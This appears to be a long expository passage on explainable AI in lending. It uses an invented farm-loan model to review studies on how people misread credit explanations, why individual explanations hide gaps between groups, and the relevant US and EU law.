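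All the workers struggled with the pictures, although the researchers had simplified them. Most thought the patches showed where the baby had jaundice, when they showed which areas had influenced the app. Only one of the 35 could use the colour scale. Many read −0.000010 as 10, and one thought the "95" in "95% confidence" was a body temperature. When the researchers used larger pictures to show greater confidence, some workers thought the pictures showed children of different ages.

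The workers already associated green with safety, yellow with warning and red with danger. Removing the colours and labelling the body parts in words helped a few of them, but the workers usually ignored text until someone asked them to read it. A farmer might similarly take a red bar labelled "greenness of fields: −0.13" as a warning that her crop was diseased. The wording "This counted against you" avoids both the colour and the minus sign, but a lender would still need to test it with farmers.

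Translation can also change the meaning. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" can mean "prophecy", and one worker concluded that the app's diagnosis was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real one. Her conclusion was safer than that of many of her colleagues, who believed a machine could not be wrong. Translators therefore need to ask local users what a word implies to them.

Spoken explanations could help people who don't read easily. Okolo and colleagues call for research on audio but did not test any. A listener can't glance back at an earlier reason, so a recording probably needs fewer reasons than a letter, and a way to replay them. People can also use recordings to pressure others. In *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) asked 20 health workers in rural Rajasthan to try a chatbot for practising conversations about family planning. Several suggested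 playing its audio to families, and the researchers warn that the tool could be used to persuade people. A loan agent could similarly play a lender's recording to end an argument with a farmer who disputes a refusal.

Stories carry a similar risk. Sehgal and colleagues cite a study by Wadhwa and colleagues in which health workers preferred chatbot messages written as stories to plain information, but relied on the stories uncritically when a case was ambiguous.

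Despite their confusion, the workers in Uttar Pradesh wanted the app to include explanations. They hoped to learn from them and to show families that the app's result was not arbitrary. The workers already had high trust in the app, and the explanations increased it even though the workers had misread them.

### Five forms of the same explanation

The farmer whose score is broken down above received 0.45. Suppose the lender refuses her because it requires at least 0.50. It could explain the refusal in at least five ways.

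A ranked list of reasons is the simplest form of explanation. The lender could say: "Two satellite readings of how green your fields were counted most against you, followed by your distance from a market. Your repayment record and the rainfall counted in your favour." This works in a letter or over the phone, but it doesn't tell the applicant how close she came to approval. If the lender lists only the reasons against her, she may also wrongly suspect that her repayment record was one of them.

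A bar chart of the same contributions also shows how large each one is. The bars for the satellite readings and distance point left, and shorter bars for repayment record and rainfall point right. She has to know that the centre line stands for the average score, or she might assume that a bar pointing right means she passed some test.

The lender could also show her three similar past applicants and what the model predicted for each. If the model rejected two who lived about as far from a market as she does and approved one who lived much closer, she may guess that distance mattered, but the model may have approved that applicant for another reason. Which cases she sees also depends on how the lender measures similarity. In a small district, she might recognise her neighbours among them.

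A rule gives conditions that nearly always lead to the same prediction, such as "The model refuses applicants whose later greenness reading is below 0.40 and who live more than 30 km from a market." Software that finds such rules reports their precision, which is the share of matching applicants who get that prediction, and their coverage, which is the share of all applicants who match. The rule is definite, but an applicant can't tell from it what would happen if she lived 29 km away.

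The last form, called a counterfactual explanation, describes what would have to change for the decision to be different, such as "We would have approved your loan if you lived 12 km from a market instead of 35." To find such a change, the lender has to run the model again with different inputs, because the contributions in the bar chart don't show what the model would predict for other values. The lender usually finds several changes that would work. A farmer can't move her land, so a change in the greenness reading would be more useful to her. But a change that reverses the prediction won't necessarily make her more likely to repay.

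Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four of these forms, leaving out ranked reasons. After eight practice applications, 288 online participants each decided whether to accept eight loan applications. Some saw only the application. Others also saw the model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy, with either no explanation or one of the four forms. The model was 83% accurate on test data, but the researchers chose loans on which it was right only five times out of eight.

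In Cau and Spano's study of loan decisions, SHAP bar charts did not significantly improve people's decisions. Participants rated statements of what would have to change for a different prediction as harder to understand than the bar charts, but the study did not test whether they understood them less. In an exploratory analysis, those statements were associated with more accurate decisions. The estimates suggest that this gain came mainly on loans the model got wrong and almost disappeared when the model was right. Cau and Spano's interpretation is that the statements may sometimes confuse people about correct predictions. Showing similar past cases had no measurable effect, although their layout was almost identical.

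Showing the model's confidence had a clearer effect, as people agreed with the model more when the confidence shown was high. The form of explanation did not significantly change this. On the two loans where the model was confident and wrong, 73% and 85% of decisions matched its prediction. A lender that adds a confidence figure to its explanations should therefore expect people to accept more of the model's predictions, including some wrong ones.

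These participants acted as loan officers. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) considered what suits a bank's customers. They asked nine legal experts to take the role of a bank's legal adviser and judge explanations of a refused loan. All nine saw a SHAP chart of how features affected the model's predictions in general. They mostly found it unclear for an average person and of little help in understanding the particular refusal. Eight saw SHAP charts for the individual customer, and they were almost evenly split on whether an average person would understand them. Some asked for plain written text instead.

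The experts also disagreed about the alternatives. Six saw examples of what would have to change for the decision to be different. Most of them thought the examples unclear for consumers, though a small majority thought they would help someone contest a decision. One said a customer could use them to check that the bank had entered her data correctly. The four who saw rules were evenly divided on whether they were clear. We can't tell from these opinions what customers would understand, and the software staff's estimates for dairy farmers show how badly experienced people can misjudge an audience. Still, the opinions give a lender reason to try a few plain sentences before a SHAP chart.

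### Which explanations help people spot mistakes

The largest test of explanations for borrowers comes from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) report an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults. Participants imagined being the applicant in five credit decisions. For each, they saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, then chose whether to accept or challenge the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

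The researchers randomly gave each person one of four types of explanation, all laid out as tables in simple language:

- The data-centric explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants.
- The features-based explanation listed only the features that the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it made approval more or less likely.
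- The combination gave the importance and direction of the features used, along with their sources and averages.
- The combination with a rule added the exact decision rule, in a form such as "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

Of the five decisions, one approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one of the wrongful refusals, the explanation listed a debt-collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile, a data error that anyone who compared the two could find.

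The remaining two refusals contained errors in the algorithm's logic. One applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit, but the algorithm considered only past debt collection. The other earned £280,000, which the algorithm ignored. Nothing in these cases contradicted the profile, so participants had to judge whether the decision made sense.

The table gives the results for the data-centric group and, for each other group, the difference from those results in percentage points. All differences of two points or more are statistically significant.

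| | Data-centric | Features-based | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct judgments** | | | | |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Logic error: relied on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Logic error: ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
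| **Correct answers on comprehension** | | | | |
| What the algorithm's role was | 46% | −5 | −1 | −12 |
| Which way a feature counted | 86% | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Which feature mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| **Opinions** | | | | |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Most people caught the data error whichever explanation they saw, and two types of explanation that described the algorithm's reasoning helped slightly. The same descriptions made the logic errors harder to spot. Adding the rule to the combination did the most harm, lowering the share who caught the reliance on one feature from 71% to 59% and the share who caught the ignored income from 36% to 31%. The data-centric group did better, and its members accepted the correct refusal about as often as everyone else, so they weren't simply more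 suspicious.

Belton and colleagues suggest that the data error was easier to see when there were fewer items to check. For the logic errors, they suggest that describing the algorithm's reasoning led people to check whether it had followed that reasoning instead of whether the reasoning was sound. A farmer who reads that the lender refuses applicants who have low greenness readings and are more than 30 km from a market may confirm that both conditions apply to her and never ask why her 20 years of prompt repayment did not count. The experiment was not designed to test either suggestion.

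Every group received some explanation, so the results can't show whether any explanation was better than none. The researchers also used a simplified model of missed payments to decide which refusals were wrong, and a participant could reasonably have disagreed about the logic errors. Real credit models are often more complicated as well. Even so, the results count against adding the decision rule by default. They support showing applicants the data the lender holds about them, including data the model ignored, as long as the lender makes clear which data the model used.

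### Checking what people have understood

A lender can test whether its explanation works by asking people questions with right and wrong answers. Four tasks cover most of what a farmer needs. They are shown here for the farmer with a score of 0.45.

| Task | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the decision | "Another farmer has the same details but lives 12 km from a market. Would the lender approve the loan?" | Yes |
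| Name the strongest reason | "What counted most against this farmer: the satellite readings, distance to market, repayment record or age?" | The satellite readings |
| Give its direction, and that of another feature | "Did the satellite readings raise or lower the score? What about rainfall?" | The readings lowered it and rainfall raised it |
| Spot a planted error | The explanation mentions three late repayments, but the farmer's file contains none. "Would you accept this decision or challenge it, and why?" | Challenge it, because the record is wrong |

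The prediction question has to suit the form of explanation. The what-would-have-to-change statement about a market 12 km away gives readers enough information to answer the question, but the bar chart alone does not. For a bar chart, the lender can hide the decision, give the average score and the approval threshold, and ask the reader to work out the result. The lender should run the model to check the answer to any question about a new case.

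People can answer some questions correctly without learning anything from the explanation. In the Financial Conduct Authority experiment, 86% of the data-centric group knew whether debt-collection accounts counted for or against an applicant, and 67% picked the most important feature, although their explanation contained neither fact. A lender should put the same questions to people who have seen only the application and the decision, and compare the scores. It should also ask about features whose direction isn't obvious, such as heavy rain, which might help one crop and damage another.

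The planted errors should include both kinds, because an explanation that helps with one may hinder with the other. Some cases should contain no error, so that a person who challenges everything doesn't get a perfect score. Each task should be scored separately, because an average can hide differences between tasks. It would have hidden the fact that participants who saw the decision rule were among the best at naming the most important feature and the worst at recognising the algorithm's role. An 818-person study of explanation charts, discussed later in connection with trust, also measured comprehension. Separate questions should test whether people understand figures on fairness between groups.

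An interviewer can ask questions aloud to people who read little and have these people describe the explanation in their own words. When Okolo and colleagues asked a worker what a label meant, they learned that she had read "95" as a temperature. With a multiple-choice question, they might have recorded only that she answered wrongly, or counted a lucky guess as correct.

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is quicker than testing them, but their answers can be misleading. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, people who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, but were worse at doing it. Cau and Spano found that the form of explanation people rated hardest to understand may have helped them most. In Uttar Pradesh, a few health workers said they understood the pictures, but their interpretations were far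 from the intended meaning and changed each time the researchers asked.

People tend to judge their understanding by how easily they followed the explanation. Cau and Spano cite research by Chromik and colleagues on an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand explanations of single predictions. They also cite Xuan and colleagues (2025), who found that explanations people considered easy to understand were both clearer and more misleading. A farmer who reads that her distance from a market counted against her will easily follow the sentence, but she may still not know how much it counted or whether the lender had the distance right.

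Self-ratings can still help a provider find explanations that people dislike or give up on. They are most useful alongside comprehension questions, because the provider can then identify people who are confident in a wrong answer. Those people are unlikely to ask for help, and a clear explanation that they have misread may harm them more than a confusing one.

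## Why the reasons for one decision do not show how groups are treated

A farmer who is refused a loan can understand every reason for the decision and still not know whether the lender's model treats smallholders worse than large farms. That depends on the results for the other applicants, which her explanation doesn't include. The explanation could be word for word the same whether the gap between the two groups' results is large or zero.

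### The same explanation in two districts

The farmer who scored 0.45 lost 0.11 because of her distance from a market. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model records only whether a farm is remote, meaning more than 30 km from a market. Suppose also that the model is linear, which means that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the software ignores links between features, SHAP's contributions then have a simple form:

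contribution = weight × (this farmer's value − average value).

A remote farm has the value 1 and any other farm has the value 0. If 440 of the 1,000 applicants are remote, the average is 0.44, so a remote farmer's contribution is the weight × (1 − 0.44), or 0.56 times the weight. A contribution of −0.11 means the weight is about −0.196. The contribution for a farmer near a market is then −0.196 × (0 − 0.44), or +0.086.

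Suppose the lender uses this model in two districts, each with 400 smallholders and 600 large farms. In the divided district, most smallholders are remote and most large farms are not. In the mixed district, remoteness is unrelated to farm size.

| | Divided district | Mixed district |
|---|---|---|
| Remote smallholders | 320 of 400 (80%) | 176 of 400 (44%) |
| Remote large farms | 120 of 600 (20%) | 264 of 600 (44%) |
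| All remote farms | 440 of 1,000 | 440 of 1,000 |
| Contribution of distance for a remote farmer | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Average contribution, smallholders | −0.071 | 0 |
| Average contribution, large farms | +0.047 | 0 |
| Gap between the groups | −0.118 | 0 |

The smallholders' average in the divided district is 0.8 × (−0.11) + 0.2 × 0.086 = −0.071. Distance lowers their average score there by about 0.12 relative to large farms. In the mixed district, distance affects both groups' average scores equally.

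A remote farmer gets the same figure for distance in both districts because it depends on the model's weight for distance, her own distance from a market and the overall average distance, all of which are the same. Distance is a proxy for farm size in only one of the districts, but she can't tell which from her explanation. Clearer wording or a better chart wouldn't help, because the explanation leaves out how many farmers in each group live far from a market. She may suspect a gap between the groups if she already knows, from living there, that most local smallholders are far from a market.

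### Splitting a gap among the features

The lender can find the gap if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Because contributions add up to the score, the smallholders' average score is the overall average plus their average contributions, and the same goes for large farms. When the lender subtracts one group's average score from the other's, the overall average cancels out:

gap in average scores = sum over features of (smallholders' average contribution − large farms' average contribution).

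This holds for any model, linear or not, as long as the lender measures everyone's contributions from the same starting point. If it instead compared each smallholder with the average smallholder, people's total contributions would average zero within each group, and the explanations would no longer show the gap.

Here is how the split might look in the divided district, with invented figures for the features other than distance.

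| Feature | Smallholders' average | Large farms' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to market | −0.071 | +0.047 | −0.118 |
| Two vegetation readings | −0.030 | +0.020 | −0.050 |
| Rainfall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repayment record | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.030 |
| Total | −0.083 | +0.055 | −0.138 |

The overall average is 0.60, but smallholders average 0.517 and large farms 0.655. Distance accounts for most of the gap, and the smallholders' better repayment records offset some of it.

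The lender approves or refuses people, though, and a gap in average scores is a poor guide to a gap in approval rates. Suppose it approves scores of 0.50 and above. If half of one group score 0.90 and half 0.40, while half of the other score 0.60 and half 0.40, the averages differ by 0.15 but the lender approves half of each group. Groups with the same average can also have different approval rates. If everyone in one group scores 0.51, while half of the other score 0.90 and half 0.12, both groups average 0.51, but the lender approves all of the first and half of the second.

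One remedy is to compute each feature's contribution to the decision itself, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. The gaps between groups in the average contributions then add up to the demographic parity gap. The lender would have to calculate these contributions separately because they differ from the contributions to the score.

Gaps in errors between groups are harder to divide among features. To divide the equal opportunity gap, the lender would average each feature's contributions to the decision over creditworthy farmers only, but it doesn't know whether the farmers it refused would have repaid. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes another method with the same limitation. It shuffles one feature's values among all the applicants, recalculates the gap in errors between groups, and attributes to that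 feature whatever part of the gap disappears, though the parts may not add up to the whole gap.

### Looking for the protected attribute

People often check whether a model discriminates by looking for sex or ethnicity among the reasons for a decision. In the farm-loan case, a similar check for farm size would find nothing because the model doesn't use it, yet the equal opportunity gap is 20 points. A model may also use an attribute that isn't among the reasons, because the lender lists only the strongest ones.

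An explanation that lists the group attribute doesn't show whether the group is treated fairly either. Suppose satellite images of small plots also take in hedges and tracks, so that healthy smallholdings look paler than healthy large fields. A model that uses farm size can correct for this and add 0.06 to a smallholder's score. The explanation of her score would then list farm size, but removing it from the model would lower her score by 0.06.

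Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, cite real cases in which using a sensitive feature left women or black people better off. They also cite research by Nyarko and colleagues in which people's views of such features could change once they learned that omitting the features can harm marginalised groups. Using a sensitive feature may still be illegal. American law, for instance, forbids lenders to consider sex, so an explanation that lists sex as a factor could prove a breach without showing which group the breach harmed.

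Schoeffer and colleagues tested how people react to these clues. They asked 600 lay people to read 14 short online biographies and decide, with a model's recommendation, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. A third of the participants saw only the recommendation. The rest also saw highlights on the words that mattered most to the model. Half of this second group saw highlights from a model trained on job-related vocabulary such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other half saw highlights from a model trained on words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband".

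The researchers chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone saw the same eight correct and six wrong recommendations. The six errors followed stereotypes. The models mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

Participants rated fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered. The recommendations were identical, so the difference can't reflect how the models treated men and women in these cases. The questions were about the model's procedures, and a person may reasonably object to a model that relies on the word "she", regardless of what errors it makes. But a provider that collects such ratings learns which inputs people dislike and very little about how the model treats different groups.

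Participants who gave the lowest ratings also overrode more of the recommendations (52%) than those who gave the highest (31%). Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlights were gendered than when they were job-related. Despite the extra overrides, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, ranging from 57% to 59%.

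Gendered highlights made error rates more equal between women and men. Participants who saw no highlights mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men professors, a gap of about 19 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to about 10 points, while job-related highlights widened it. Gendered highlights led participants to label more women as professors and more men as teachers, whether or not the labels were correct. This narrowed the gap because the researchers had chosen model errors that followed stereotypes. If the model had erred in the other direction, the same shift could have widened the gap.

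### When a proxy carries the bias

The gendered words in that experiment were easy to spot, but a farmer who reads "distance to market" has no such clue. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) compared these two situations using loans.

Their data came from Prosper, an American website for small loans. The researchers gave each past borrower an invented gender, so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They also gave each borrower an invented university, and made women's colleges a strong proxy for gender. One model was directly biased because it used gender, and another was biased through the proxy because it used the university.

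The study analysed responses from 350 people in the United States, who each judged two sets of ten loan applicants. For each applicant, they saw the model's prediction and five ordinary features, such as loan size and the borrower's occupation, plus either gender or university. About 60% of them also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. In every set, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The women's rate was 0.67 times the men's, below the four-fifths threshold.

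The researchers did not mention fairness before the first ten decisions. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders. The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths test. Some of the participants who saw universities also got a chart showing which colleges were linked to women, while the others got only a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies.

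The table shows how each change affected participants' fairness ratings and the parity of their own decisions. Ratings are on a five-point scale, and a lower rating means participants noticed more unfairness. Parity is the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men, and a higher figure means participants treated women more equally. Figures in bold are statistically significant.

| Change | Direct bias: rating | Direct bias: parity | Proxy bias: rating | Proxy bias: parity |
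|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added, nothing disclosed | **−0.89** | **−0.13** | +0.11 | **−0.10** |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Bias and college links disclosed, no explanation | | | **−0.42** | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | −0.01 | +0.09 | **−0.43** | **+0.10** |
| Bias and college links disclosed, with explanation | | | **−0.66** | **+0.16** |
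| Explanation and bias disclosure, compared with neither | **−1.01** | +0.01 | **−0.27** | −0.03 |
| Explanation and both disclosures, compared with neither | | | **−0.46** | +0.03 |

Explanations alone helped participants notice the bias when the charts included gender, but made no significant difference when the charts included university instead. We would expect this from the farm-loan arithmetic. Participants who saw universities didn't know any applicant's gender, so they couldn't work out how men and women had fared, and the charts didn't show it.

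More worryingly, explanations made decisions less equal between women and men with either kind of bias. People who saw explanations accepted women less often than people who saw only the prediction, by 13 percentage points when the bias was direct and 7 points when it came through the proxy, with no significant change for men. Many had noticed the direct bias and followed it anyway. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. Some participants who saw a bar counting against a women's college wrote that the applicant hadn't gone to a good college. Participants who saw no chart relied on their own ideas of which colleges were good.

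Explanations also raised measured accuracy, by 4 points for direct bias and 2 for proxy bias. This is weak evidence in their favour, because the researchers had built the bias into the repayment outcomes, so a person who accepted fewer women was more often scored as correct.

Telling people about the bias worked best when they could also see the charts. When the bias came through the proxy, the two disclosures together lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 and raised parity by 0.16. But in the last rows of the table, people who had both the charts and the disclosures showed no gain in parity over people who had neither, so the disclosures mostly undid the harm the charts had done.

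Some people didn't know what to do with the information. One recognised a women's college and was concerned about gender, but didn't "quite know how to discern that from these charts". Another reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Everyone received at least one disclosure between the two sets of ten, so the changes from the first set to the second may partly come from practice, or from hearing that fairness mattered. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of explanations alone by comparing separate groups before any disclosure, so that result doesn't have this problem. Participants acted as loan officers, while a refused farmer sees one chart instead of ten and has even less information for judging how the model treats groups.

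### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

The explanations discussed so far describe the model correctly, but explanations may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* for methods that explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it. Fidelity here means how well the simpler model's predictions match the complicated model's.

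The study used four public datasets, covering income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On the bar-exam data, LIME's explanations of a neural network matched the network 21 percentage points less often for the worst-served racial group than on average. On the income data, the difference between men and women was also about 21 points. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. The gaps were much smaller when the model being explained was itself simple.

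Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how this distorts a judgment about fairness. Write the imitation's prediction for each person as the model's prediction plus an error. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

imitation's demographic parity gap − model's demographic parity gap = difference between the groups' average errors.

The lender's model approves 69% of large farms and 45% of smallholders, a gap of 24 points. Suppose an imitation of the model approves 66% and 57%. Its average errors are −3 and +12 points, which differ by 15, so anyone who judged the lender by the imitation would see a gap of 9 points. If the errors were the same for both groups, the imitation would be inaccurate but would show the right gap.

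SHAP had no fidelity gap when it used all the features, because its contributions always add up to the prediction. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as a lender would by giving only two or three reasons. If a few features determine most large farmers' scores while smallholders' scores depend on many features with small effects, a short list will explain more of the decision for the large farmers.

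Training the imitations to pay more attention to badly fitted cases narrowed the gaps for LIME on three of the four datasets but did not close them. Making the underlying model fairer also narrowed them in most cases without closing them. At about the same time, Dai and colleagues found differences between groups with other measures of explanation quality. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the subject, argues that researchers should treat the fairness of explanations as a separate field, because neither a fair model nor good explanations on average guarantee that explanations are fair.

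### The case for explanations as a way to find unfairness

Many researchers have nonetheless expected explanations to expose discrimination. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) sorted such claims from 175 articles into seven kinds and quoted supporters and critics of each.

| Claim: explanations… | Objection quoted in the survey |
|---|---|
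| help achieve fairness in general | A decision that anyone can inspect may still be unfair |
| let people report whether a model meets a fairness measure | Many leading tools lack features needed to detect bias |
| let people find the sources of unfairness | LIME can't detect biased data, or faults in how developers chose or processed the model |
| let people reduce unfairness | The likely result is a model that ignores protected attributes, which doesn't make it fair |
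| inform people's judgment of fairness | Dishonest firms can cover up unfairness with misleading explanations |
| improve people's impression of fairness | The impression got worse when explanations helped people understand a biased distribution |
| let people apply their own idea of fairness | False impressions may lead people to follow wrong advice or reject good advice |

Deck and colleagues conclude that claims linking explanations to fairness are often vague about the kind of fairness involved and who benefits. They also point out that one can check a model against a group fairness measure without explanations, by comparing its decision rates across groups.

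The strongest claims concern experts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), an influential early survey, suggested that a model's designer could discover hidden links between ordinary and protected features by studying how the output responds to each input. Splitting the gap in the divided district is a similar analysis, and it identifies distance as the main cause. But the designer needs every applicant's contributions and group to do this, and the refused farmer has only her own contributions.

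A single explanation can sometimes expose direct discrimination. If the lender told a woman that it would have approved the same application from a man, she could object without any statistics. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) accepts that explanations can in principle uncover this kind of discrimination, but says they cannot reveal many other aspects of fairness, such as who gathered the data and who framed the problem. *Explaining Models* (2019) found experimentally that explanations of how changing a feature would change a prediction were the best at exposing that feature's unequal impact. However, they worked only for people who already thought it unfair to use the feature, and few people already object to the use of a feature such as distance from a market.

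The most recent optimistic evidence comes from Daish and colleagues, who had 48 lay people in the United States decide whether to grant parole to offenders whose records they had balanced by race and sex. Participants decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of how biased the AI was between ethnic groups and how much each feature added to the bias. The researchers generated the recommendations and charts artificially. They report that people treated the groups significantly more equally with the chart than alone.

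The design gives a reason for doubt, because chance produces larger gaps between groups when people make fewer decisions. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences couldn't cancel out. The last column of the table gives the average gap for someone who made every decision by tossing a fair coin.

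| | Decisions | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 22.9 | 27.3 |
| With recommendation | 16 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results. But the observed gaps are so close to the coin-toss figures that they give little reason to think the chart had an effect. Even if the effect is real, it doesn't support relying on the reasons for individual decisions, because the chart showed participants how groups were treated, which a farmer's list of contributions leaves out.

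### What the law requires lenders to explain

The law has mostly followed the individual approach. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. Businesses with revenues above $1 million get written reasons only on request. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her.

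None of this covers the results for other applicants. With some exceptions, Regulation B also forbids lenders to ask about race or sex when the loan isn't a mortgage, so many of them lack the data to calculate a gap between groups. For mortgages, except those made mainly for agriculture, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act makes many lenders report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex along with each decision. Outsiders can use the published data to compare approval rates.

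Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions that rely on a high-risk AI system and significantly affect someone. A person who believes such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act counts scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk. A farmer who borrows in her own name would be covered, but crop insurance isn't on the list.

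The Act's main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them, and those for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act and was originally due to apply from August 2026, so it is less clear whether it applies in the meantime. EU data-protection law already entitles people subject to fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved.

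Under the AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system must, where appropriate, describe in its instructions how well the system performs for particular groups of people. Those instructions go to the lender that uses the system. Neither Article 86 nor Regulation B gives a refused farmer the right to see them or the lender's approval rates for smallholders and large farms.

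## Showing users the results for each group

A lender can publish those rates without waiting for a law to require it. It has to decide which groups to compare and which measure to use, work out how much of any gap could be due to chance, and explain the result so a farmer can understand it.

### Choosing groups and measures with the people affected

Applicants may want a credit model checked for bias between groups other than those developers usually compare, which are based on sex, race or age. Luo and colleagues showed 26 lay participants a model trained on 1,000 German borrowers and asked which of its 20 features a fairness check should cover. Participants picked six on average. Sex and foreign-worker status got 21 votes each and age got 20, but 15 people chose whether the applicant had given a telephone number, and 12 chose the number of dependants. Only the size of the loan got no votes.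 Ten people changed their rankings after working through the fairness measures, so a lender should ask again once people have seen some results.

Farmers might add tenancy or distance from a market to the list, but every extra comparison makes a false alarm more likely. If a lender compares 20 pairs of groups that its model treats alike, a test with the usual 5% error rate will still flag about one pair. The lender should therefore settle the list before calculating any results, and publish the results for everything on it.

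People also need to choose a fairness measure. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) gave 18 lay people an hour each with a program that explained eight measures. The program showed borrowers as small pictures, sorted them into coloured blocks by group and outcome, and calculated each measure from the counts in the blocks. Participants ranked their three favourite measures, then met in teams to agree on a choice.

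No one ranked demographic parity first. Seven people preferred conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who are alike in a relevant way, such as having similar savings. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a person's prediction would stay the same if the record gave a different sex or age. Five chose consistency, which asks whether similar people get the same prediction. Two people ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency equally, so they are counted under both. On average, participants would accept a gap between groups of up to about nine percentage points, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 30.

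All three teams chose to combine conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, but they disagreed about which to apply first. One team decided mainly by voting. Another insisted on unanimity, reached deadlock and then compromised. In the third, a few people dominated the discussion. A lender that holds such meetings should record the disagreements as well as the outcome.

Participants in the 2026 study could also design their own measures. Luo and colleagues collected 128 pairings of a feature with a measure. Counterfactual fairness was again the most common choice, with 31 pairings. Another 28 used measures the participants had designed, mostly by combining existing ones. Equal opportunity was used in 20 and demographic parity in none. Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different features, so a single published figure would not have satisfied most of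 them.

The farm-loan model would do very well on the two measures that the *EARN Fairness* teams settled on. The model doesn't use farm size, so changing a farm's recorded size wouldn't change any predictions. It therefore fully satisfies counterfactual fairness, at least in the 2026 study's version, which changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Yet it wrongly refuses loans to 30% of creditworthy smallholders, compared with 10% of creditworthy large farms.

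Conditional statistical parity can hide a gap as well. Suppose the lender compares only farmers with similar repayment records:

| | Large farms approved | Smallholders approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long repayment record | 351 of 390 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Short record or none | 63 of 210 (30%) | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| All applicants | 414 of 600 (69%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

The gap is zero in the first two rows and 24 points in the last because far fewer smallholders have a long record. If lenders turned smallholders away in the past, those smallholders never had the chance to build one. One participant in *EARN Fairness* made a similar objection, that age affects credit history, so comparing people with the same history may not be fair to the young.

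A lender should therefore show people the results of each measure for the lender's model before asking them to choose. Neither study tested whether participants understood the measures they picked. Eight of the 18 people in the first study found the program mentally taxing, and nine of the 26 in the second said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand.

### When the groups differ to begin with

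People's views of a gap also depend on what they know about its cause. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate the fairness of hypothetical cancer-detection systems. In one example, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate, and a model trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated three systems trained on both races. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% accurate for Race B.

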